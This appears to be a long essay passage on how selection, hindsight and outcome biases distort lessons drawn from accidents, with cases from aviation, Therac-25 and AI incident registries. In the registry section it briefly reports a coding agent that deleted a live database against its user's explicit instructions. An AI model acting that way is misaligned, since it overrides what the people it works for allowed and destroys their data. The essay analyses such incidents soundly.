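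Someone who knows only about the crash could suspect many causes. The crew lost their airspeed readings near tropical storms, heard a stall warning, and never applied the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The thirteen other flights rule out most of these as sufficient causes. All thirteen lost airspeed readings in stormy air, and one had invalid readings for 3 minutes and 20 seconds without a break, much longer than the initial fault on Air France 447. Stall warnings sounded on nine. Four crews did not recognise the problem as unreliable airspeed, and the BEA found no sign that any of the thirteen had applied the procedure. The main difference was that the other crews held the plane roughly level or descended, while the pilot of Air France 447 pulled the nose up and kept it there.

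The most informative comparison is a flight outside the thirteen, which the BEA left out of its study because no crew report was available but added separately because it resembled the crash. In November 2003, ice blocked at least two speed probes on an A330 flown by the Brazilian airline TAM. Both pilots pulled the nose up, one of them as far as the control would go, and the plane reached 13 degrees nose-up with the stall warning sounding repeatedly. But this crew responded to the warnings by pushing the nose down hard, and the plane's altitude varied by less than 600 feet. The comparison suggests that the initial pull was recoverable and that the response to the stall warning mattered more, although a single flight can't settle this.

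The set can also be used to argue that the risk was low or that it was high. Thirteen safe endings are only weak evidence of low risk, because if one such failure in thirty led to a crash, thirteen in a row would still end safely about 64 per cent of the time. Even so, Airbus and the European regulator drew some comfort before the crash from the incidents they knew of. The thirteen flights are also evidence that crews routinely skipped the procedure on which the safety assessment relied, which is worrying for training. The crash alone could not have shown this, because the omission might have been one crew's lapse.

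The crash of Air France 447 showed that its Thales airspeed probe could ice up. Showing that this model did so far more often than the Goodrich probe took records of other flights and a rough idea of how many planes carried each model. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) counted at least 38 airspeed failures at high altitude or in icing on Airbus A330s and A340s between November 2003 and October 2009, including the crash. Only three involved a Goodrich probe, although most of the world's A330s and A340s carried that model. The older Thales model on Air France 447 was involved in 27 of the 36 events on a list that the BEA had published.

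Even this set is incomplete. The BEA's second interim report, from December 2009, gave Airbus's count of 32 earlier events that ice in at least two probes could explain. Airbus had learned of twelve of them only after the crash. Air France knew of nine events on its own planes and found six more when it searched its flight recordings. Another airline found fourteen in its recordings, of which its crews had noticed and reported only four. FlightGlobal reported that the BEA also had incomplete data on some 40 other events.

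Among the events Airbus knew about on the day of the crash, one airspeed failure in 21 had ended in disaster. Including the events that came to light afterwards, the figure was one in 33. If crews everywhere had reported only four in fourteen, the 20 other events Airbus knew about would represent about 70, and the figure would be one in 71. This last estimate is guesswork, because one airline's crews may not be typical. But missing reports clearly make airspeed failures look more dangerous than they were, because a crash is certain to be counted and a harmless failure may not be.

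The harmless endings also affected which incidents were reported to the regulator. According to the BEA's final report, Airbus classed these incidents as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", partly because the aircraft's systems had worked as designed. Airbus did not have to notify the regulator of incidents in that class, and the regulator was told of no new cases on these aircraft between November 2005 and September 2008. It then learned of two because the director of a small airline, Air Caraïbes, had written to the French authorities. At a meeting that December, Airbus presented 17 cases from 2003 to 2008, but its later count implies 22 for roughly the same period.

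After the crash, people paid attention to events they would previously have ignored. In October 2009 an A330 flying from Japan to Australia lost the captain's airspeed reading for about five seconds, with no effect on its path, and the ATSB published a full investigation. Nobody had investigated a similar failure on the same aircraft in March, before the crash. The flight recorder data from March was gone by October, so the investigators had to rely on stored fault messages and the crew's memories. They could still calculate a rate of fewer than five such events per million flight hours, based on two events in the more than 400,000 hours that two Australian airlines had flown their A330s since 2003.

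### How an AI incident gets into a database

Aviation missed many of these events despite having flight recorders, professional crews and reporting rules, and AI has less of all three. Most public collections of AI incidents depend on news reports and voluntary disclosures. An incident has to pass through six stages to enter such a collection: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope.

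For an AI accident to be recorded, someone must notice the harm and trace it to an AI system. A company will usually notice that its customer database has disappeared, but a patient who put off seeing a doctor because of a chatbot's advice may never find out that the delay mattered. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that public reports usually lack the activity logs and written reasoning that investigators would need to trace the harm. Even developers can struggle to find the cause of a problem. When an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, the cause was not obvious to the company because each change had looked beneficial on its own.

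Next, someone has to record the incident as an AI incident, which insurers may not do. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the risk from AI agents is still covered by ordinary cyber and liability policies that do not mention AI. A claim under such a policy may look like any other computer failure. The paper recommends that insurers pool their incident data, that governments require disclosure of severe incidents, and that the United States set up an anonymous reporting system like the one NASA runs for aviation.

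Whoever holds the record must then make it public. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the reporting laws in May 2026. The European Union requires reports of some serious incidents, but no rule requires the authorities to combine or publish them. California's law covers only a few leading developers and the most serious events, again without public disclosure. After that, a database's editors have to find the incident, which is easier if it was sudden, dramatic and reported in English. Finally, the incident has to fit the database's definition, so a registry of agent failures will exclude a biased hiring program, however much harm it does.

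Small differences at each stage multiply, as in the example below, which uses invented rates. Two kinds of harm each happen 10,000 times a year, and each rate is the share of incidents reaching a stage that go on to pass it.

| Stage | AI agent deletes a company's data | Chatbot's bad advice delays medical care |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Attribution | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Recording | 0.8 | 0.4 |
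| Disclosure | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Capture | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Scope | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| All six multiplied | 0.078 | 0.0014 |
| Incidents in the database | about 778 | about 14 |

Each rate differs between the columns by at most a factor of three, but the database contains 54 times as many deletions as delays. A reader who relied on the counts would badly misjudge which problem was more common. Changes in reporting can also distort trends. If journalists became twice as likely to find stories about deleted data, the count would double even if agents deleted data no more often than before.

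Mengesha and colleagues write that a raw count of incidents mixes up how readily people report them, how much people use AI, and how often each use does harm. They propose estimating harm and exposure separately and treating the recorded total as a lower bound on harm. To test this, they searched one database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm, and found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. But an entry can cover one person or many, and when they estimated the harm behind each entry, the total rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Three of the 2025 entries were composites, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. Entries in the database rose sixfold and estimated harm rose more than 5,000-fold, but neither increase measures how much more dangerous chatbots became.

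### What a registry of agent failures can estimate

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is unusually explicit about these limits. It covers AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using software tools or controlling machines. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, found 602 candidates, merged the duplicates and ended up with 487 records disclosed between 2022 and September 2026, each with a supporting quotation from a source. In one, from July 2025, a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database although its user had repeatedly told it not to change anything.

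The registry separates harm that happened from harm that someone showed to be possible. Real harm occurred in 179 of the 202 records of attacks in the wild or failures without an attacker, but in only five of the 285 records that came from security researchers' disclosures and demonstrations. The overall share of records involving real harm, 38 per cent, therefore mainly reflects how many researchers publish. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, 24 per cent involved real harm, or 40 per cent if the ten websites that supplied the most records are left out.

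Kumar and colleagues state that their counts do not estimate how often incidents happen, how risky a given company's products are, or how well safeguards work. They do not know how many agents are in use or how many tasks were attempted, so they cannot calculate a rate the way researchers studying self-driving cars can divide crashes by miles. They also note that successful safeguards are seldom reported. If a safeguard stops 99 bad actions and lets one through, the public may hear only about the one. For 390 of the 487 records, they could not tell from the sources how the safeguards had performed.

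In the registry, real harm appears in 8 per cent of the records for AI assistants and 54 per cent of those for fully autonomous systems, but this difference is very weak evidence that autonomy is dangerous. Most of the records for assistants came from researchers who had demonstrated a weakness, while many of those for autonomous systems came from real events. In a separate check on the full registry, Kumar and colleagues gave each level of autonomy the same mix of sources. The share of records with real harm then ranged from 34 to 45 per cent and didn't rise steadily with autonomy. Some of the groups in this check contained only one or two records, so it doesn't show that autonomy is harmless.

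Researchers can sometimes calculate how wrong a figure based on incomplete data could be. In 113 records, it was debatable whether the agent had acted or had played some other part. As coded, 33 per cent of the records in which an agent acted involved real harm. Kumar and colleagues calculated that this share could be anywhere from 27 to 42 per cent, depending on how the doubtful records were labelled.

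The same approach can be applied to incidents that never reached the registry. Srivastava and Sah recommend bounds of a kind developed by the economist Charles Manski, which widen as the unreported fraction grows. Suppose a share s of the recorded incidents involved real harm, and a fraction u of all incidents went unrecorded. At one extreme none of the unrecorded incidents did harm, and at the other all of them did, so the true share lies between

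(1 − u) × s and (1 − u) × s + u.

If 24 per cent of recorded incidents have a given feature and a tenth of all incidents are missing from the registry, the true share is between about 22 and 32 per cent. If half are missing, it is between 12 and 62 per cent, and if nine tenths are missing, between about 2 and 92 per cent. The width of this range always equals the fraction missing, so a larger registry narrows it only by reducing that fraction.

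Missing incidents affect comparisons more, because both shares are uncertain. With recorded shares of 54 and 8 per cent, the bounds no longer show which group has the higher true share if the same fraction of incidents is missing from both groups and that fraction is more than about 32 per cent. These bounds assume the worst case, and someone who knows how reporting works can often narrow them. The conclusion then also depends on that knowledge, which should be stated openly.

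The registry is still useful despite these limits. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a test suite with 1,054 cases for AI agents. Every InjecAgent case involves an attacker, while the registry has 92 failures that happened without one. A developer who relied on InjecAgent would leave a whole class of real failures untested. This conclusion only requires that such failures exist, so it holds no matter how much data is missing.

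### Technologies that people gave up

Selective retelling also helps the case for optimism about AI. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in a public debate in 2023 that people had always greeted new technology with alarm. He mentioned Socrates's objections to writing, the Catholic Church's fear of the printing press and claims that train passengers would be unable to breathe. The investor Marc Andreessen made a similar argument that year in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. On this view, people usually overestimate the dangers of new technology, so they are probably overestimating the dangers of AI.

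Collections of foolish predictions include warnings about writing, printing and trains, which are all still in use. By contrast, passengers no longer cross the Atlantic in hydrogen airships, builders in many countries no longer insulate houses with asbestos, and shoe shops no longer X-ray children's feet to check the fit. People who warned about these things were right, so their warnings don't appear in such collections. Judging a whole group by the members that lasted is called survivorship bias, and because of it these collections can't be used to estimate how often new technologies turn out to be safe.

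Warnings that people acted on may also be missing from the record, or may even be counted as mistaken. Many people remember the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 as a false alarm, but the damage was small partly because programmers had heeded the warning and spent years correcting the date fault.

The optimists' better argument is that the surviving technologies were once dangerous and engineers made them safer by learning from accidents. Early engines often caught fire, for example, and engineers responded with firewalls and extinguishers. A list of survivors gives this argument some support, because it shows that the process has worked many times. But the list leaves out the attempts that failed, and the argument applies to AI only if the early failures are small enough to learn from. A list of abandoned technologies would be just as poor a guide in the other direction. As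 with the hired soldiers, anyone who wants a rate would have to collect the warnings first and then follow up all of them.

### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) observe in *Anthropic Shadow* that people can't find an event in their own past that would have prevented them from existing, so no survey could include one. Craters and volcanic deposits record many disasters, but none that ended human life or kept humans from evolving. They argue that estimates based on the Earth's history will therefore understate the probability of the deadliest kinds of event, such as very large asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions. They call this gap in the visible past the shadow, and its effect is strongest for severe and recent disasters.

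Their simplest model has one possible catastrophe. It happens with probability P and, if it happens, wipes out humanity with probability Q. Among the histories that still contain people at the end, the share with the catastrophe in their past is

P(1 − Q) / (1 − PQ).

Suppose P, the probability that the catastrophe happens, is 0.5. If the catastrophe kills everyone one time in ten, it appears in 47 per cent of the histories that have survivors, close to the true figure. If it kills everyone nine times in ten, that share drops to 9 per cent, and if it always does, the share is zero. Survivors who treated their own past as a fair sample would conclude that catastrophes that usually or always kill everyone were rare or impossible.

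Critics accept the arithmetic but deny that it makes survivors' estimates too low. Teruji Thomas's *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) accepts that nobody could discover an extinction in their own past, but argues that this does not create a bias like survivorship bias. The disagreement is about whether survival itself counts as evidence. The chance of surviving twenty centuries is about 12 per cent if the risk of extinction is 10 per cent per century, and about 98 per cent if it is 0.1 per cent, so survival favours the lower risk by about 8 to 1. Anyone who takes survival for granted loses this evidence, because all survivors have a past without extinction, whatever the risk was.

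In an example from the philosopher John Leslie, a prisoner faces a firing squad of expert marksmen, and all of them miss. He could not have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss, so it seems odd to take his survival for granted. A researcher who interviewed only surviving prisoners, without knowing how many had died, would have a biased sample because survival determined who was in it. The prisoner, by contrast, has learned something about the one squad he faced.

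A defender of the anthropic shadow can reply that the universe may contain a great many inhabited planets. Even if the risk were high, some of them would have survivors with a peaceful past, so the existence of such survivors is no surprise. Critics answer that people on Earth know something more specific, which is that this planet survived, and that this was less likely if the risk was high. Jessica Taylor (2023) argues in the post *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* that the shadow fails under both leading theories of how to reason from one's own existence. The critics seem to have the better case, although philosophers still disagree about those theories.

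Another objection is that survivorship bias may have little effect in practice. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) concluded from our species' roughly 200,000 years of survival that the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. They found it unlikely that survivorship bias had distorted these limits. The limits also agree with the typical lifespans of other mammal species, whose extinctions people can observe.

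Enough people survived the Therac-25 accidents, the 2003 blackout and every other case described so far to write about them, so the shadow can't explain a shortage of accidents of that size. It could affect only the observation that no AI system has yet wiped out humanity. If Thomas is right, that observation is still evidence that past systems were unlikely to do so.

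## How knowing the outcome shapes accident accounts

Readers of an accident account usually know how the accident ended, even when nobody picked it to make a point. Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an event more predictable after learning that it happened. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge the same decision more harshly because it happened to end badly. Suppose someone bets their savings that a fair die won't land on six, and it lands on six. Everyone still agrees that the chance was one in six, so there is no hindsight bias. But outcome bias may lead people to think less of the bet than if it had won.

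Arguments from accidents often depend on judgements about both whether the accident was predictable ("they should have seen it coming") and how good a decision was ("the company was reckless").

### What the experiments found

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), Fischhoff gave students in Israel short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, each with four possible outcomes. One group estimated the probability of each outcome without knowing what had happened. Four other groups read the same text with an added sentence saying that one of the outcomes had occurred, a different one for each group, so three of the four were told something false.

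In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher average probability if they believed it had happened. The increase averaged 10.8 percentage points and ranged from 3.6 to 23.4. In one group, students who did not know the result gave the British a 34 per cent chance of winning, while those who believed the British had won put it at 57 per cent.

The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. According to the text, British officers had learned caution only after some sharp defeats. Students who thought the British had won rated this fact 5.8 out of 7 for relevance, and those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1. The increase was still 9.2 points when Fischhoff asked other students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and 8.7 points when he asked them to guess how uninformed students had answered.

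Later research suggests that the effect is real but modest. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.36 to 0.42). If answers follow a bell curve, the average person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than about 65 per cent of those who don't. The effect was smaller for real events and case histories than for general-knowledge questions, and attempts to reduce it did not work. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), an earlier review of 122 studies, also called the overall effect small, with a correlation of 0.17. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the original experiments, with 890 participants, and two failures.

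Outcome bias can be larger, and it affects professionals. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists, who did not know the study's purpose, to review 21 cases in which a patient was harmed. They wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent lowered the share of reviewers who called the care appropriate by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28 points. The difference was significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

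People show outcome bias even when they disapprove of it. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, had students rate medical decisions and gambles. The students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated one of these experiments with 692 people and found effects of 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. The effect was still 0.64 among participants who had said that outcomes should not count.

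Outcome bias can distort reassuring stories as easily as alarming ones, because a company that releases a poorly tested system and harms nobody will tend to look prudent. Hindsight bias can also encourage either alarm or reassurance. Someone who finds an old accident obvious in retrospect may conclude that its engineers were careless and that AI developers will be too, or that any attentive engineer would see the next accident coming.

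### Judging a precaution after the flood

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how people judge whether someone should have taken a precaution, which is the judgement that matters most in accident reports. They gave 76 Stanford students a story in which the city of Duluth could pay an operator $100,000 a year to raise a drawbridge when the river threatened to flood in winter. One flood would cost $1 million. Under a common American test of negligence, people should take a precaution if it costs less than the harm multiplied by its probability. The operator was therefore worth hiring only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10 per cent.

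Some students heard the evidence at a planning hearing. The others heard nearly identical evidence at a trial, after a barge and ice had jammed under the bridge and the river had flooded a bakery. At the hearing, 6 of 25 students (24 per cent) would have hired an operator, while 29 of 51 (57 per cent) at the trial held the city liable for not hiring one. About half of the trial group had also heard the judge warn them about hindsight and ask them to imagine other outcomes, but these instructions made almost no difference.

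The students judged alone, unlike a jury, and a trial invites people to assign blame in a way that a hearing does not. Kamin and Rachlinski also point out that people may underestimate disasters that have not happened yet, so the students at the hearing may have been the ones who were wrong. The experiment can't show which group was closer to the truth.

Such a gap makes blame after an accident weaker evidence of carelessness. Suppose Duluth's decision was reasonable, and suppose 90 per cent of people would condemn a careless decision whether or not they knew the outcome. One person's condemnation before the flood would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.24, or 3.75, in favour of carelessness. After the flood, the ratio would be 0.90/0.57, or about 1.6.

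### How far the outcome should change the verdict

Some of the shift may be reasonable. Hedden argues in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* that an outcome is evidence about what the earlier evidence supported. A juror who reads about a derailment does not know everything the railway's staff knew, and may also misjudge how strongly the known facts pointed to danger. Since evidence usually points towards the truth, learning that the train derailed should make the juror somewhat more confident that the warning signs were strong.

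Bayes' rule gives the size of the justified shift in a simple case. Let μ be the reviewer's average estimate of the risk that the earlier evidence supported, and σ the standard deviation of the reviewer's uncertainty about it. If the reviewer treats that risk as the event's actual chance, learning that it happened should raise the estimate to

μ + σ²/μ.

Suppose a reviewer thinks the Duluth evidence supported a risk of either 5 or 15 per cent, with equal confidence in each. The reviewer's mean estimate (μ) is 10 per cent, with a standard deviation (σ) of 5 percentage points. Learning of the flood should raise that estimate to 12.5 per cent, which crosses the legal threshold, so some students at the trial could have found against the city without making a mistake. A reviewer who was certain that the risk was 10 per cent should not have changed the estimate.

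The larger shifts are harder to defend. To justify moving from 34 to 57 per cent on the British victory, a student would need a σ of about 28 points, which is roughly the σ of someone who considers every figure from 0 to 100 per cent equally plausible. Hedden accepts that people can shift too far, or for bad reasons such as protecting their self-esteem. A reply, *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias* (2024), argues that psychologists often recognise his point and design their studies around it, and that ample evidence for both biases remains.

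The legal essay *Hindsight Evidence* offers a useful rule that courts should treat an outcome as evidence to the extent that it is more likely under one side's version of the facts than under the other's (the likelihood ratio). By this rule, two overdoses at Tyler within three weeks were strong evidence that the machine was dangerous, but much weaker evidence that anyone at the hospital could have known it.

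### Where investigators stop looking

Rasmussen points out in *Event analysis and the problem of causality* that every cause of an accident has causes of its own, so investigators rely on a pragmatic rule to decide how far back to trace them.

The 1988 accident on Aloha Airlines Flight 243 shows how much this matters. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) describes how the Boeing 737 lost an eighteen-foot strip of its fuselage at 24,000 feet. The pilots landed, but a flight attendant died. An investigator who looked only at the metal would blame corrosion and fatigue. One who looked further would ask why the fuselage had not torn safely, as Boeing had designed it to. Straps in the skin were supposed to contain any crack up to 40 inches long, and engineers believed that inspectors would catch cracks before they grew past that length. But tiny cracks along a row of rivets suddenly joined into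 one longer than 40 inches. The official report also criticised the airline's maintenance programme, but the airline protested that it had followed the regulator's rules and that its practices were typical.

These stopping points support different lessons, about metal, design assumptions or companies. Someone who cites the accident to show that companies neglect safety is relying on the investigators' decision to trace the causes back as far as the airline. Downer prefers to stop at the engineers' beliefs, which he considers well founded although they turned out to be false. He calls this an "epistemic accident". Stopping there is also a choice, and it suits his argument that even perfectly careful people could not rule such accidents out.

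Investigators also bring assumptions about how accidents happen. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, by Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, examined eight investigation manuals and found that all of them used what it calls complex linear models, in which several factors combine along a path to the accident. The causes investigators find reflect the model they start with, and those causes usually become the problems that people fix. *What you find is not always what you fix* (2010), a later study by Lundberg and colleagues, examined how factors other than the causes also influence what investigators recommend.

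A tally of causes across many reports therefore partly reflects which causes the manuals have headings for. If most manuals have a heading for human error and none for commercial pressure, human error will look more common even if the two contribute to accidents equally often.

### Warnings that came to nothing

Accounts of disasters often list ignored warnings. According to Downer, the sociologist Barry Turner studied a series of disasters in the 1970s and found that unheeded warnings had come before every one. Charles Perrow, another sociologist, disagreed about some accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a tag hanging from a switch covered a light that would have shown operators that backup valves were closed. Perrow argued that nothing beforehand distinguished the covered light from the countless small irregularities in any working plant, and that it seems significant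 only in hindsight. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter, whom Fischhoff quotes, wrote after studying the attack on Pearl Harbor, "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear."

One way to test such claims is to count the similar warnings that came to nothing. Malfunction messages were routine when the operator at Tyler pressed the key to proceed after Malfunction 54, a choice that looks reckless in hindsight. Suppose a clinic sees 20 messages a day for 250 working days, and one of them accompanies an overdose. An operator who investigated all 5,000 messages would find nothing 4,999 times. Her choice is therefore understandable, but that does not excuse a manufacturer that built a machine with so many uninformative warnings.

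A claim that people ignored a warning should therefore count for little unless a document dated before the accident described the hazard specifically enough for its reader to act, and similar warnings had proved right often enough to justify the cost of acting. The second condition requires the same comparison of cost and expected harm that the students made for Duluth.

### Tyler on 7 April 1986

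The decision to put the Tyler machine back into service, four days before it overdosed a second patient, is a good case for this test. According to *Medical Devices*, the hospital's physicist, Hager, was convinced that the machine was working properly. He knew that a patient had been hurt on 21 March and that the machine had twice shown Malfunction 54. A sheet on the machine called this a "dose input 2" error, and an AECL technician testified only later that the phrase meant a dose either too high or too low. Two AECL engineers had tested the machine for a day without reproducing the message, and Hager had found its calibration satisfactory. AECL had assured the hospital that an overdose was impossible and that the company knew of no others.

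He did not know about the software fault, or that an extreme overdose could make the display show an underdose. Anyone judging his decision fairly has to leave out both facts.

Some of what he did know still pointed to danger. A day of tests could easily miss a rare fault. If the fault affected one treatment in 500, engineers running 100 tests had an 82 per cent chance of missing it. AECL's staff had suggested that an electrical problem caused the burn, but an independent engineering firm found that the machine did not seem capable of shocking a patient. This removed the main explanation other than an overdose and left the injury unexplained. One could reasonably argue on these grounds alone that the machine should have stayed off. The decision to use it again looks mistaken but hardly reckless, given that the manufacturer had vouched for it, it had treated more than 500 patients without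 a serious accident, and people were waiting for treatment.

AECL's assurances are much harder to defend, because it had information that Hager lacked. According to *A History of the Introduction and Shut Down of Therac-25* (2003), AECL learned of the Hamilton overdose in July 1985 and told all users to check the machine's settings by eye before every treatment. It blamed a microswitch without proof, and withdrew the instruction after modifying the switch, which it claimed had made the machine 100,000 times safer. The hospital in Yakima had also reported an injury, and a patient in Georgia had sued. *A History of the Introduction and Shut Down of Therac-25* says AECL learned of the lawsuit in November 1985, but *Medical Devices* reports that AECL said it learned of it around the time of the Tyler accident.

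So not every judgement that an accident was foreseeable is hindsight. AECL received specific warnings, several of them in writing, and other people acted on them at the time by asking AECL for an independent check on the turntable. Nobody has published a count of burn complaints that turned out to be unrelated to the machine, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. But it would have had to be very high to excuse AECL. The injuries in Georgia, Hamilton and Yakima were all real overdoses. Even if AECL had also received 27 mistaken complaints, one complaint in ten would have been right, which is ample reason to investigate a machine that can kill.

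The engineers who visited Tyler may have an excuse, because *A History of the Introduction and Shut Down of Therac-25* finds no evidence that anyone at AECL told the staff who handled later accidents about the Georgia case. This shifts the fault from the engineers to the company, although *Medical Devices* notes that the quality assurance manager was among the staff who gave Tyler the assurances.

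The same test applies to later critics. *Medical Devices* argues that the first phone call about the Georgia patient should have led to an extensive investigation. That may be right, but hindsight makes this judgement easy, since a manufacturer receives many calls. The book's claim that the lawsuit should have triggered an immediate response is stronger, because a lawsuit alleging an overdose is a much rarer and more specific warning.

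### When the event itself is in doubt

It is unclear whether some well-known accidents happened at all. In February 2021, officials in Oldsmar, Florida, announced that a hacker had taken control of the city's water treatment plant. Good Morning America reported that the intruder had raised the setting for lye, a caustic chemical, from about 100 to 11,100 parts per million for a few minutes before a staff member reversed it. Connecticut Public (2021) reported that the local sheriff said someone had clearly been trying to harm people, although investigators did not yet know whether the breach had come from inside the country. A joint federal advisory then warned other water plants about hackers.

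Two years later Al Braithwaite, the former city manager, gave a different account, calling it a "non-event" that staff had resolved in two minutes. According to Route Fifty's *Florida city water cyber incident allegedly caused by employee error* (2023), an employee had clicked the wrong buttons and then reported his own mistake. In FOX 13 News' *'Hack' of Oldsmar water plant reported two years ago*, Braithwaite said that the FBI had investigated for four months and that its conclusion "was it didn't happen". ABC Action News' *FBI and former city manager say Oldsmar cyberattack never happened* reports that the FBI also believed an employee was probably responsible. CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?* concludes only that there may have been no outside hacker.

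If Braithwaite is right, the event suggests that an employee could raise a chemical setting more than a hundredfold by mistake, but it doesn't show that attackers can poison a town's water. Officials said in 2021 that the water would have taken more than a day to reach customers and that alarms would have detected the change, so the event was still some way from a disaster.

A story often told about AI has even less evidence behind it. An army trains a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, to recognise tanks in photographs. It does well in tests but fails in the field, because the pictures of tanks were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Versions of the story differ on the country, the decade and which pictures were sunny, and nobody seems to have traced it to a documented experiment.

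Doubt about an event reduces the likelihood ratio, because the evidence is then only that people tell the story. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.3 if some claim is true and 0.1 if it is false, so that the event itself would have a ratio of 3. Let t be the probability that the story circulates if the event happened, and f the probability that it circulates anyway if it did not. The ratio for the story is

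(0.3t + 0.7f) / (0.1t + 0.9f).

If nobody would tell the story without the event, f is zero and the ratio is still 3. The ratio falls to about 1.9 if f is a tenth of t, to about 1.2 if f is half of t, and to 1 if the story would circulate just as readily without the event. A claim's probability would rise from 10 per cent to 25 per cent if f is zero, but only to about 12 per cent if f is half of t.

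For Oldsmar, f was probably higher than it seemed in 2021, because experts had predicted such an attack for years and a mistaken report was easy to believe. Anyone who raised their estimate of the threat to water plants because of Oldsmar should now reverse most of that increase. The estimate should not end up noticeably lower than it was before Oldsmar, since the absence of an attack on one plant is almost equally likely whether such attacks are common or rare.

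For the tank story, f is presumably close to t, because the story is short, funny and useful to teachers whether or not it happened. Teachers can still use it to explain how a network might learn the wrong feature. To get evidence that networks do this, someone could photograph tanks only on cloudy days, train a network on the pictures and test it on pictures taken in sunshine.

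## When a lesson from one system carries over to another

Anyone who applies a lesson from one system's accident to another system has to show that the two systems are similar in the relevant ways. Philosophers who study such analogies call the better-known system the source and the other the target. In arguments about AI risk, the source may be a space shuttle, a reactor or an airliner, and the target is usually an AI company or something it has built.

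### Which similarities matter

Counting the similarities between two systems is an unreliable way to decide whether a lesson carries over, because many similarities have nothing to do with the conclusion. Textbooks often recommend it anyway, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013). The philosopher Peter Achinstein observed that "has the same colour as", applied to swans, follows the same logical rules as "is congruent with", applied to lines. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to conclude that lines of one length do too.

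A similarity can even weaken an argument. For example, microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica than it is today. But the argument is stronger for that earlier Mars, because cold makes life harder.

In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed three conditions for a sound scientific analogy. The source and target must share observable features, those features must be causally connected in the source to whatever one wants to infer, and the target must not be known to lack anything essential to that connection. Critics found these conditions too strict. In 1749, for example, Benjamin Franklin predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, because lightning shared twelve features with the "electrical fluid" in his laboratory, which points did attract. His argument was good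 even though he knew of no causal link between those features and the attraction. Critics also objected that a difference may be essential for one conclusion and irrelevant for another.

Paul Bartha's later account keeps the core of Hesse's. It requires a clear connection in the source between the known similarities and the inferred feature, and a reason to think the same connection could hold in the target. The connection may be causal, statistical or mathematical. A critical difference, or disanalogy, affects something the connection depends on, and a single one can defeat the argument. The Therac-20's independent circuits were such a difference, and they mattered more than everything the machine had in common with the Therac-25.

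Some analogies are meant to make a conclusion probable, and others only to show that it deserves investigation. An analogy that meets Bartha's conditions may do the second without justifying any particular probability.

### Comparing systems where they are likely to differ

Looking for critical differences can require knowing so much about the target that the source becomes unnecessary. Someone who already knew every step by which a chemical causes cancer in people would not need to study rats. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle. In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), he proposes comparing the two mechanisms only at the stages where they are likely to differ in a way that would change the conclusion.

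Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* recounts Steel's main example, which is aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould. Aflatoxin causes cancer in rats, but researchers had not found that it did in mice. People exposed to it had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes the same disease. Researchers could not ethically give aflatoxin to volunteers, so they compared how the three species process it. The early steps were similar in all three, but mice then detoxified the compound very effectively, while rats and people did not. This difference made the rat a better guide than the mouse, although nobody had traced the whole process in people.

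The best place to compare two systems is a late step that every route to the outcome must pass through. In the Therac machines, that step was the moment the beam came on. Without reading any of the code, an engineer could have compared what was able to stop the beam in each machine.

Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, argues that Steel's method is less useful for predictions. In the aflatoxin case, both the exposure and the cancers had already occurred in people, and researchers were trying to connect them. Suppose that free bed nets reduced malaria in one region, and a charity wants to know whether they would do so in another. The nets work only if people hang them up, and some might use them for fishing instead. Statistics from a region that has never had nets can't show which they would do. Khosrowi suggests asking the people who live there, though he warns that their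 answers may be mistaken or self-serving.

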